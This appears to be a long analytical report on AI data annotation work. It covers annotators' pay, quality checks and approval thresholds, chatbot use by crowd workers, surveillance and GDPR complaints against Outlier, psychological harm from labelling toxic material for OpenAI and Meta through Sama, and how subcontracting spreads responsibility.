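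The records would need to show each worker's country, type of task, hours of every kind and total pay after fees. Researchers could then calculate each person's effective wage and report the spread of wages, instead of dividing average pay by average hours. Publishing the price the client paid would show how much intermediaries kept.

Measuring the effects of higher pay requires an experiment. A marketplace could randomly assign new projects to different pay rates, hold those rates for several months, and have reviewers who don't know the rates check the answers. The marketplace would need to record how many people applied, how long they stayed, how accurate they were, and whether clients moved the work elsewhere. The results would show how much a living wage costs a developer and whether better data offsets any of that cost.

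## How annotators are monitored, rejected and removed

Requesters check annotators' work because some of it is unusable. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed MTurk workers and discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete, even though it had admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97%.

Nobody can read every answer on a large platform, so software does much of the checking. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software assigns work, measures it, sets pay or removes workers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* treats algorithmic management as part of an exploitative business model. That description fits controls that mostly cost honest workers money better than it fits those that catch fraud.

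### Hidden test questions

Requesters mix hidden test questions, whose answers they already know, into the real work to catch people who click without reading.

Suppose a requester hides ten test comments in a batch, with three possible labels for each, and rejects anyone who gets fewer than eight right. Someone guessing at random would pass about three times in a thousand. A careful worker who agrees with the answer key 90% of the time would fail about one batch in 14, and would have a 30% chance of failing at least one batch in five. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements, especially if one person wrote the key and the comments are sarcastic.

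These tests are good at catching guessers but not chatbots. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that language models can answer typical attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", arguably better than people can. A model that agreed with the answer key 95% of the time would pass the ten-question test 99% of the time, more often than the careful worker. Xu and Malkin recommend adding attention checks that people must answer in their own words.

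### Agreement with other annotators and reviewers

Requesters also compare annotators' answers to catch careless workers and correct individual mistakes. If three annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if most people misread a sarcastic comment, so that each annotator has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority is right just 35% of the time.

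Majority voting can improve the data on many tasks, but it is a poor basis for penalising individuals. A worker who notices sarcasm looks careless if the other two annotators miss it. Huang and colleagues give the example of African American English, which some annotators wrongly label as offensive. Someone who knows the dialect could lose points for labelling it correctly. Careful people can also disagree, as the academics who worked on Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit did.

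Outsourcing firms and expert marketplaces often add one or more levels of reviewers. A reviewer can catch faults that no answer key covers, such as a legal rubric that gives a model credit for citing a repealed law. But the annotator may have to wait for the review and then accept the judgement of someone who knows less about the subject. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. That research found that quality analysts had more authority than moderators, even when the moderators had relevant knowledge. The finding does not show whether a second reviewer makes labels more accurate.

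### How three rejections can lock a worker out

Approval-rate thresholds are meant to exclude people with a record of bad work, and some evidence supports them. Huang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Peer and colleagues, which suggested admitting workers with at least 500 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate. They also cite Kummerfeld, who found in 2021 that data quality fell significantly when the thresholds were lower than about 2,500 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate.

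Approval-rate thresholds hurt honest workers because each rejection takes many approvals to offset. A worker needs 49 approvals for every rejection to meet a 98% threshold, and 99 to meet a 99% threshold.

Suppose three workers have each had 1% of their tasks rejected, and a requester with a faulty answer key then wrongly rejects three more tasks from each.

| Earlier tasks | Approval rate before | Approval rate after | Still meets 98%? | Still meets 99%? |
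|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 200 | 99.0% | 97.5% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.7% | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 99.0% | 98.9% | Yes | No |

The newcomer needs 47 approvals in a row to regain access to jobs that require a 98% approval rate. All three workers need 297 in a row to get back to 99%, and they have to earn them from requesters with lower thresholds. At 5 cents a task, each worker lost 15 cents in pay, which matters much less than losing access to those jobs.

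A requester who rejects a whole batch, as AI Insights did in 2022, can do this to many people at once. Workers quoted by Huang and colleagues thought a 99% threshold mostly kept out newer workers rather than bad ones. The table supports this view at a 98% threshold, which only the newcomer fell below.

### What MTurk workers told researchers

Huang and colleagues reviewed the research and read workers' posts on Reddit before writing their survey. The survey covered pay, privacy, quality checks, offensive content and unclear instructions, and workers were paid $2.50 for about ten minutes. After removing spam, the researchers had answers from roughly 150 workers in the United States. The answers conflicted with several practices NLP researchers had picked up from each other.

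**Time limits.** Researchers often set a minimum time to catch people who answer without reading. But 41.5% of the workers said they did other things until the minimum had passed, and one Reddit user described making lunch before submitting a survey. Another 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they finished too fast. Some requesters reject the fastest and slowest 5% of responses, so they reject ten people in every hundred even if all of them worked carefully.

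Time limits stop workers from holding on to tasks they have abandoned, but a slow, conscientious worker can run out of time and lose the pay. Most workers, however, thought the timers and time estimates they saw were about right. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting anyone for how long they took unless no human could have worked that fast.

Some researchers accepted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification. Workers called this filter unreasonable more often than any other, at 55.9%. One worker said that Amazon had not awarded the qualification to anyone since 2019. If so, requesters who required it excluded everyone who had joined since then, however good their work.

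Researchers ask for demographic details to find out who is labelling their data, but 52.0% of the workers said they would answer untruthfully about their age and 41.5% about their gender. A team that compares how men and women label the same tweets may therefore have some workers in the wrong group. Explaining why the question matters and letting people skip it might produce fewer but more honest answers.

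When a question was confusing, 69.1% of surveyed annotators wanted to know its purpose and 50.0% wanted more context. Requesters could easily provide both, and doing so could prevent some of the mistakes they later punish.

About 40% of workers said a requester's approval rate, the share of submitted work the requester accepts, affected how hard they tried, and 36.2% said it affected whether they started the task. Requesters who reject work freely may therefore deter the careful workers they want.

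The survey is better evidence of how workers get round the controls than of how the controls affect accuracy, because nobody compared labels collected with and without them. The sample may also be unusual, since 70.4% of respondents said they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the low wages in Hara and colleagues' logs.

### Annotators who use language models

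An annotator paid per task can earn more per hour by pasting tasks into a chatbot. The requester then pays more for the answers than the chatbot would have cost, and may publish them as human data.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that 33% to 46% of workers on one MTurk task used a large language model to do it. In June 2023 the researchers paid 44 workers $1 a summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's writing, using 320 summaries by ChatGPT, the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The classifier was 99% accurate on test examples.

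The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's work, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be. The sample was small, so the confidence intervals for the two figures are wide and together span 20% to 61%. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose a task that is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot, so the share may have been lower for simple labelling.

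The researchers checked the classifier against a log of each worker's keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier judged all five to be human-written. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human-written summaries would still pass all five about 24% of the time. Stronger evidence came from thirteen pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract. The classifier flagged ten of them, which suggests that the workers had pasted in a chatbot's output.

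Later estimates differ greatly between platforms. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the summary task with 168 workers on Prolific in July 2023 and put model use at 33% to 35%. Two years later, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy while recording what they typed and pasted. They suspected model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on MTurk, even though they required MTurk participants to have an approval rate above 98% and at least 100 approved tasks.

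Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. This is a bigger problem for accusing a particular worker than for estimating how common the practice is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of model-written answers and 9% of human ones. If 80 out of 1,000 workers use a model, the detector flags 72 of them and 83 honest workers, so more than half of those flagged are honest. If 800 use a model, it flags 720 of them and 18 honest workers, so only about 2% of those flagged are honest. A flag from the same detector could therefore be reasonable evidence against a worker on MTurk but poor evidence against one on Prolific.

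A false-positive rate of 9% is plausible. In the July 2023 study, the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries whose writers had not copied any text, though some of those writers may have retyped a chatbot's answer. General-purpose detectors can also miss much machine-written text. GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT.

Some workers who use a model have not cheated in any obvious sense. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 study participants who said they used models to polish their answers, not to create them. Annotators who write in a second language have more reason to want this help. Polished and generated answers can look the same. A requester who objects to polishing needs to say so beforehand.

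Preventing model use does not always improve the data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, data quality fell. On Prolific, they asked people not to use AI and then suspected nobody in a group of 50, but AI use was already so rare there that the difference could be due to chance. They recommend recording keystrokes, because pasting was a relatively reliable sign of model use, and they told participants about the recording before the survey began. They also tested AI agents that can fill in surveys through a web browser. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, so a direct question about AI is worth including, although newer agents might answer differently.

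A requester can leave a suspicious answer out of the dataset and still pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected of cheating, so no honest worker lost money or approval rating by being wrongly suspected. The objection is that paying cheats attracts more of them. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues suggest paying people for a short qualifying task and using the results to choose workers for the main job. The requester then pays for some bad work at the start but has less reason to reject work later.

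### Screen recording and identity checks

Outlier, Scale AI's marketplace for annotators, can record their screens while they work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the notice Outlier published in August 2026. On monitored projects, the software captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it needs them for an investigation, and that the tool does not record the webcam or microphone.

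Screen recording could catch annotators who paste tasks into a chatbot or bill for hours they didn't work. But it can also capture other browser tabs, private messages and information about other people. An annotator using a chatbot to help with a personal letter could appear to be cheating. Under the notice, an automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

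Identity checks are meant to stop people from working on accounts bought from someone else. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, with one advertisement showing an Outlier dashboard. A buyer can work under another person's name, so a client that pays for a native Dutch speaker may get someone who isn't one. Outlier uses a company called Persona to check identity documents and selfies at sign-up and periodically afterwards.

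An honest annotator has to hand over a record of her face, and she cannot change her face if the record leaks. Outlier's policy allows verification data to be kept for up to two years after her last contact with the company. She may also fail a check because she looks different from her photo, as the Uber driver did in Gray and Suri's example.

Scale AI told Reuters that it uses such tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). These are legitimate aims, but the company's reported statements don't include figures for how much fraud it catches or how often it suspends someone by mistake. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitoring improves the data enough to justify the burden on workers.

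### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, on behalf of individual Outlier workers. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator leads the case. Two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators.

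The complaints concern tracking software, repeated face checks and unanswered requests for personal data. The Dutch complaint describes a recording of a worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and other companies. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The filings Reuters reviewed mention as many as 19 trackers. Four workers say they asked Scale AI for their data and got no answer.

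noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of people on Outlier at more than 900,000. That is the size of the platform, and the complaints do not establish how many of those people it tracked.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

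Consent may be harder to rely on than that reply suggests. Under the GDPR it must be freely given, and an annotator who refuses screen monitoring cannot do paid work on projects that require it. In its own notice for that tool, Outlier relies instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires the company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. The notice does not cover the web trackers, which are also harder to defend as quality control. A noyb lawyer, Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Outlier says in its privacy policy that it shares some personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

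### Losing the account and the records

Deactivation stops a fraudulent worker from submitting more work. If a platform deactivates an honest worker by mistake, she loses her income and her record of approved tasks, and she may lose pay she has already earned. MTurk has made such mistakes, and Turkopticon won a process for reversing them.

Outsourcing firms can remove people more quietly by letting their contracts run out. To contest either kind of decision, a worker needs to know what the company recorded about her. Tighanimine and colleagues used the GDPR's right of access to find out, working with five former content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama. The law can protect workers outside Europe if the company handles their data through its European operations. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama had an office in the Netherlands.

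The moderators sent their requests between November 2024 and March 2025. Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied, then supplied some of the data when the moderators persisted. Teleperformance required people to use an online form on which they could not request access and a portable copy together, and it once sent a broken link. Four of the five moderators eventually received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their non-disclosure agreements. The companies had not given workers copies of these documents when hiring them.

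The documents show that the moderators could know little about the standards they had to meet. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for reaching "set targets", but the contracts did not specify the targets. One Sama moderator received a performance rating of 0 and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings in the same salary review. The moderators said that managers monitored them constantly but never showed them their scores, and that mistakes made under pressure to work fast counted against them. Sama renewed one worker's contract for only one week.

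The audit covered five people, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their jobs, so they cannot represent the whole workforce. Tighanimine and colleagues present it as a test of the method, and as a test it partly succeeded. The workers obtained contracts they could use in court, but little information about how the companies had judged their work. One Sama moderator's files lacked a performance rating. Teleperformance said it deleted appraisals, attendance records and access logs once a former employee had been off its system for more than 12 or 20 months. A moderator who wants to see her appraisals may therefore have to ask while she still works there, when her manager is deciding whether to renew her contract.

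## Disturbing material and psychological harm

Developers pay some annotators to read and label descriptions of rape, torture and child abuse, and use the labelled examples to train filters that recognise abusive text. These filters can block a chatbot's abusive answers and remove similar passages from its training data. Annotators who rank a model's answers may also see disturbing text. If a user asks how to harm himself and one of the model's replies explains how, the annotator has to read that reply before marking it down.

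Red-teamers provoke such replies to find out where a model's safeguards fail. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes a cycle in which they get the model to produce something harmful, record what it was and how much damage it could do, and start again. Red-teamers often role-play with the model, so they help write the disturbing text as well as read it. At a hacker convention in 2024, four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!"

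Disturbing material may take up a growing share of annotators' time. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as machines take over routine labelling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive tasks.

### How far research on moderators applies

Most research on psychological harm concerns content moderators, who judge live posts rather than training data. They often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) explain that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as unwanted memories of what they saw.

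Repeated exposure to other people's suffering can also cause such symptoms in police officers and social workers. Annotation has more in common with moderation than their jobs do, so the same is probably true of annotators.

Rates of illness among moderators are a poor guide to rates among annotators. Moderators see many photographs and videos, while annotators of language data mostly read. Annotators' exposure also varies, from an afternoon labelling hateful tweets to months reading about sexual abuse. They may spend longer on each item than moderators do, since a 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes to read. Research on moderators is even less useful for predicting the effects of writing abusive prompts, a task specific to red-teaming.

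### The toxic-text project for OpenAI

In the best-known annotation case, workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviewed four of the workers, who all remained anonymous.

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, suicide or torture in graphic detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of such material for ChatGPT.

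Most of the workers were junior labellers on a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also had to cover its buildings, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and it disputed several of the other figures.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
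| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The disagreement over the number of passages matters because that number determines how much abusive text each person read. If the average passage was 300 words long, 200 passages would come to 60,000 words, or about four hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Seventy passages would take less than an hour and a half.

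All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read, in which a man had sex with a dog in front of a child. The workers said the pressure to be productive left little time for counselling, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Four people out of about 36 are too few to show how common such reactions were, and Perrigo reports no medical diagnoses. But their accounts agree on the main points, and the documents support their descriptions of the task and the pay.

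OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and mental health care to Sama. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them opt out without penalty.

Sama ended the work eight months early. It had also begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and said it cancelled all its work for the company after OpenAI sent instructions that included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Four Sama employees said managers told them the reason was bad publicity from an article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

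Most of the labellers moved to other projects that did not pay the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling Sama's managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Ending the work protected the labellers from reading more of the text but cut their income, as one would expect from Zwolinski's argument about taking away people's best option.

### The December 2025 survey

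Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025. They sent a ten-question online form through a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective, and did not pay respondents. Members of a collective may have worse experiences than other workers or know more people in the trade, so the results do not represent all Kenyan annotators.

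Of the 134 respondents, 60 (45%) said they saw graphic content every day, 25 said every other day, and 45 said never. The remaining four gave answers such as "sometimes".

These figures do not show how much of the exposure came from annotation. 120 respondents labelled data, but 67 also did content moderation, where exposure was especially common. The question counted hate speech as graphic content alongside violence and sexual abuse, so daily exposure could mean anything from a few insulting comments to hours of video. The form also had no ready-made answer between "every other day" and "never", so someone who saw such material once a month had to write in an answer or choose one that didn't fit.

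About half the respondents (65) worked 40 to 60 hours a week. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month before tax (42 people), and only one person earned more than $500. Someone in that pay band who worked 40 to 60 hours a week earned between $0.77 an hour (60 hours a week at $200 a month) and $1.73 an hour (40 hours a week at $300 a month).

Wilson and colleagues found no consistent link between exposure and pay, even when they took hours and experience into account. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the market pays annotators extra for unpleasant work, as Sama did with its bonus. The pay bands are wide, and dividing 134 respondents by hours and experience leaves few people in each group.

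Daily exposure was more common among the 79 people who said they had worked directly for a big technology company (51%) than among the other 55 (36%), but the survey had no question about whether the exposure happened in that job. Some respondents may also have misunderstood "directly", since 51 people said they had worked directly for OpenAI, whose best-known project in Kenya went through Sama.

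The survey didn't ask about health, so it shows how often these workers met disturbing material but not how many it harmed.

### Medical evidence from the Kenyan litigation

The largest set of diagnoses comes from former Facebook moderators who are suing Meta and Sama in Nairobi. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for a psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81% of those assessed, about 117 people, as having severe PTSD.

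The medical reports describe nightmares, flashbacks and paranoia. One woman developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand. A senior doctor's diagnoses are better evidence of illness than answers to an online form. About 117 severe cases among people who had done the same job is a serious finding, whatever the overall rate.

But the 81% can't be taken as the rate of PTSD among moderators, let alone annotators, because people with severe symptoms have more reason to join a lawsuit about working conditions and to volunteer for an assessment. If none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 63%. If 500 people had done the job over the years and nobody outside the claim had severe PTSD either, it would be 23%. Stockwell does not report how many people did the job between 2019 and 2023, the period the claim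 covers, so the true rate could be well below 81%.

Some claimants may also have had PTSD before they started the job, or distress from other causes. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes an interview with a moderator identified as Wabe, who had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia. He worked with dozens of other migrants and refugees in similar circumstances. The claimants had also lost their jobs. This makes it harder to tell how much of their illness the job caused, though it doesn't make their diagnoses wrong.

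Doctors have also described PTSD in a moderator outside Kenya. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) reports a case from a hospital in Barcelona. A single case cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators.

To estimate the rate of psychological harm, researchers would need to assess a random sample of people when they start the job, follow them even if they leave, and compare them with similar people in other low-paid office work, such as call-centre work. For annotators, the sample would have to include people who only read text.

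### Intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses

Sama decided in 2023 to stop content moderation and language work and focus on labelling images and video. Its annotators still saw disturbing material. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's staff in Nairobi were reviewing private footage from Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant.

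The newspapers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. The annotators labeled objects such as plants and vehicles, and checked transcripts to see whether the assistant had answered users' questions correctly. Workers said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and pornography. One said, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

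Gioino (2026) explains in *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* that the footage came from users who had agreed to share data for AI training. The other people in it had not necessarily consented. In one case, a pair of glasses left on a bedside table recorded the owner's partner.

Meta said it filters the data before contractors see it, for example by blurring faces. Sources in the investigation said the filtering did not always work, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*.

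These reports are strong evidence that annotators saw private footage, but they contain no diagnoses of psychological harm. The annotators' complaint also differs from the moderators'. Watching a stranger undress is less likely to cause PTSD than watching a beheading, but it makes the annotator take part in an intrusion she did not choose and may find shameful. She could be more upset if she recognises the person.

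In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a large contract, HapaKenya reports. Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed two weeks earlier that it was investigating the glasses. Sama attributed the job losses only to the end of the contract.

### Does the harm come from the material or the conditions?

If the material itself causes the harm, better management can help only by limiting how much of it people see. But if most of the harm comes from quotas, secrecy and a lack of care, a well-run company could do the same work much more safely.

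The symptoms suggest that the material itself contributes to the harm. The labeller had recurring visions of a passage he had read, and the moderator's fear of dotted patterns followed a particular image. A review described in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* also found high rates of secondary trauma among legal professionals whose clients had been through traumatic events, although lawyers rarely have to read a set number of passages per shift.

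Workers' accounts suggest that working conditions also affect how much harm disturbing material does. Wabe had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each post. In January 2022, he opened a video of a massacre in Ethiopia and recognised friends among the victims. Hellerstein reports that Wabe asked for a five-minute break and his supervisor refused. Managers could have given him time to recover and somebody to talk to, although this would not have made the video harmless.

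Secrecy could prevent people from getting that support. A worker who thinks her non-disclosure agreement forbids her to describe her work may not tell her family or a doctor why she can't sleep. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* used court records and confidentiality agreements to investigate what 30 former workers alleged about Meta's outsourced operations. Such documents show that companies imposed secrecy, but not how much the secrecy added to anyone's distress.

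Some secrecy also protects the people in the footage. According to Business Standard (2026), workers on the smart-glasses project told the Swedish newspapers that they could not bring their own devices into the office, a rule meant to prevent leaks. People who had been filmed undressing would probably want that rule kept. An agreement could forbid annotators to share footage or identify anyone in it, but still let them tell a doctor, a partner or a union what kind of material they see.

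The effect of quotas is hard to separate from the effect of the material because a higher quota usually means reading more of it. A fair test would give two groups the same 70 abusive passages a day. One group would read them over a full shift with breaks, and the other would finish them in two hours and then label harmless text. If the second group became more distressed, time pressure would be the likely cause. A third group with 150 passages and no time pressure would show the effect of volume. The Kenyan evidence includes no such comparisons.

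The most plausible reading of the existing evidence is that the harm begins with exposure to disturbing material, and that working conditions affect how much of it annotators see and how well they recover. On this reading, companies cannot blame the content for harm that shorter shifts might have prevented, or assume that good counselling makes unlimited exposure safe.

### Protections and the evidence for them

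*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limits on daily exposure, clear ways to opt out, mental health support, and spreading difficult tasks across a team. These suggestions are sensible, but there is little evidence on how well each works for annotators.

A warning before the task lets people decline it, which is also a condition of informed consent. It doesn't change the material for those who continue, so it mainly protects people who are in a position to refuse. Wabe felt he could not leave because returning to Ethiopia was not an option. Warnings also depend on the requester knowing what is in the data. Someone hired to label plants and vehicles would not expect to see a video of a stranger in the bathroom, but Meta could have warned annotators once the first such videos appeared.

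Workers are less free to opt out of disturbing material if they lose money by doing so. A Sama labeller who moved to ordinary work lost a bonus that made up 29% of her combined salary and bonus. A company could avoid this by continuing to pay the bonus for a few months after someone leaves a distressing project.

Daily limits are the most direct protection because they reduce exposure whether the harm comes from the material or the pace of work. Nobody has established a safe number of passages, and a stated limit may not be followed in practice. OpenAI believed Sama limited exposure, while workers described targets of up to 250 passages a shift. A client could check the actual workload from the time-stamped labels it receives.

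Rotation spreads the exposure over more people. If a project has 10,000 abusive passages, five annotators would read 2,000 each, while 50 would read 200 each. The larger team is safer if harm mostly comes from long exposure, but it puts more people at risk if a single passage can leave someone with recurring visions. Sama assigned one team to each subject, so some people read about sexual abuse all day when they could have alternated with hate speech or harmless text.

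Workers need paid time to attend counselling. A labeller with a target of 150 to 250 passages a shift would fall 17 to 28 passages behind during an hour with a counsellor, unless her manager lowered the target. This could explain why Sama's workers said they rarely saw a therapist, even though the company offered them "at any time".

It is harder to show that such support works than to show that a company offers it. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a tailored support programme for 18 months, using their own reports of how they felt. Long follow-up is useful because symptoms can change over time. But if the most distressed people leave the job and the study, the average can improve even when nobody has got better. Researchers need to keep in touch with those who leave and compare participants with similar moderators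 who did not get the programme.

Meta says moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white. This may make the images less distressing, but a moderator may still have to remove the blur to decide what an image shows. Text has no good equivalent, because a summary that spares the annotator the details might leave out the wording she needs to judge.

Machine pre-filtering can reduce the total amount of abusive text people read, but it can also increase how much each annotator reads per hour. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 comments, of which 50 are abusive. A model confidently labels 880 harmless comments and 20 abusive ones, leaving 100 for the annotator, of which 30 are abusive. She reads 30 abusive comments from the batch instead of 50, but they make up 30% of what she sees, up from 5%. If her quota stays at 1,000 comments a day, she will work through ten such batches and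 read 300 abusive comments, six times as many as before.

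## Who is responsible when annotation is subcontracted

OpenAI said it had left pay and mental health care to Sama, an outsourcing firm, which is the usual arrangement in subcontracted annotation. The annotator has a contract with the outsourcing firm but none with the developer. If her pay is too low or the work makes her ill, the developer can say that it isn't her employer, and the firm can say that the developer's price and deadline left it little choice.

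### From the client's contract to the annotator's desk

Sama's *Master Service Agreement*, its standard terms for customers, shows how such contracts divide responsibility. Large clients can negotiate their own terms, so Meta's contract may have differed.

For each project, the customer and Sama signed a "statement of work" that fixed the fee and could set technical specifications and a procedure for accepting the labels. Neither side could change the statement alone. Sama could use subcontractors but remained liable for their work. The standard terms set no wages, working hours or limits on exposure to disturbing material.

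A client can still affect wages and pace through the fee it pays, even if it mentions neither. Suppose it pays an annotation firm $20,000 for 100,000 labels, and annotators make 100 an hour. The firm receives $20 for each hour of work. After setting aside $12 for offices, managers and profit, it has $8 left for the annotator. If the client negotiates the fee down to $15,000, the firm receives $15 an hour. If the $12 stays the same, the firm can cut the annotator's pay to $3 an hour, or keep paying her $8 and raise her target to about 133 labels an hour.

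The agreement also capped what Sama and a customer could owe each other at the project's fees for the previous 12 months. If a customer had paid $2 million in that period and a court ordered it to pay injured annotators $5 million, the customer could recover at most $2 million from Sama. The cap doesn't limit what annotators can claim from either company, because they never agreed to it. But annotators also couldn't enforce any promise in the agreement, because it excluded third-party rights.

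Sama promised to cover customers' losses from claims over death or bodily injury caused by its own wrongdoing. Who would pay for psychological harm might therefore depend on whether a court counted it as bodily injury. Another clause barred Sama and its customers from recruiting each other's project staff, including annotators, for two years, except through general job advertisements.

Day-to-day control was less clearly divided than the contract suggests. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed an annotator, identified as Grace, who trained Meta's AI systems from Sama's Nairobi office. Sama recorded her attendance, while Meta's system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. "Everything was on their software," she said. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on working conditions, found that Sama based daily targets on average team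 performance and tied the length of workers' contracts to clients' projects.

| Decision | Client's part | Sama's part |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Agreed the fee | Agreed the fee |
| Tools | Meta supplied software for its projects | Had its own platform, SamaHub |
| Monitoring | Meta tracked productivity | Tracked attendance |
| Daily targets | OpenAI denied setting any | Calculated them from team averages |
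| Wages | Influenced them through the fee | Set them |
| Length of the job | Could end the project | Offered fixed-term contracts |

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss group Personaldata.io mapped work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. An annotator at the start of such a chain may not know whom to complain to.

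### How much power clients have over their suppliers

In March 2026, SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, published Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Silva identified at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18 of them. The suppliers are less able to spread their risk than the technology companies are, because a single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue.

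In 2024, Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, an annotation company that got about 30% of its revenue from Google. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. Annotators on the Google project had won a pay rise the year before. Google said it wanted to work more efficiently and would move the work to new suppliers.

Scale AI lost business for a different reason. Google cut ties with the company, reportedly to keep Google's plans from a competitor, after Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 full-time employees and 500 contractors. It told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to annotators' earnings or opportunities.

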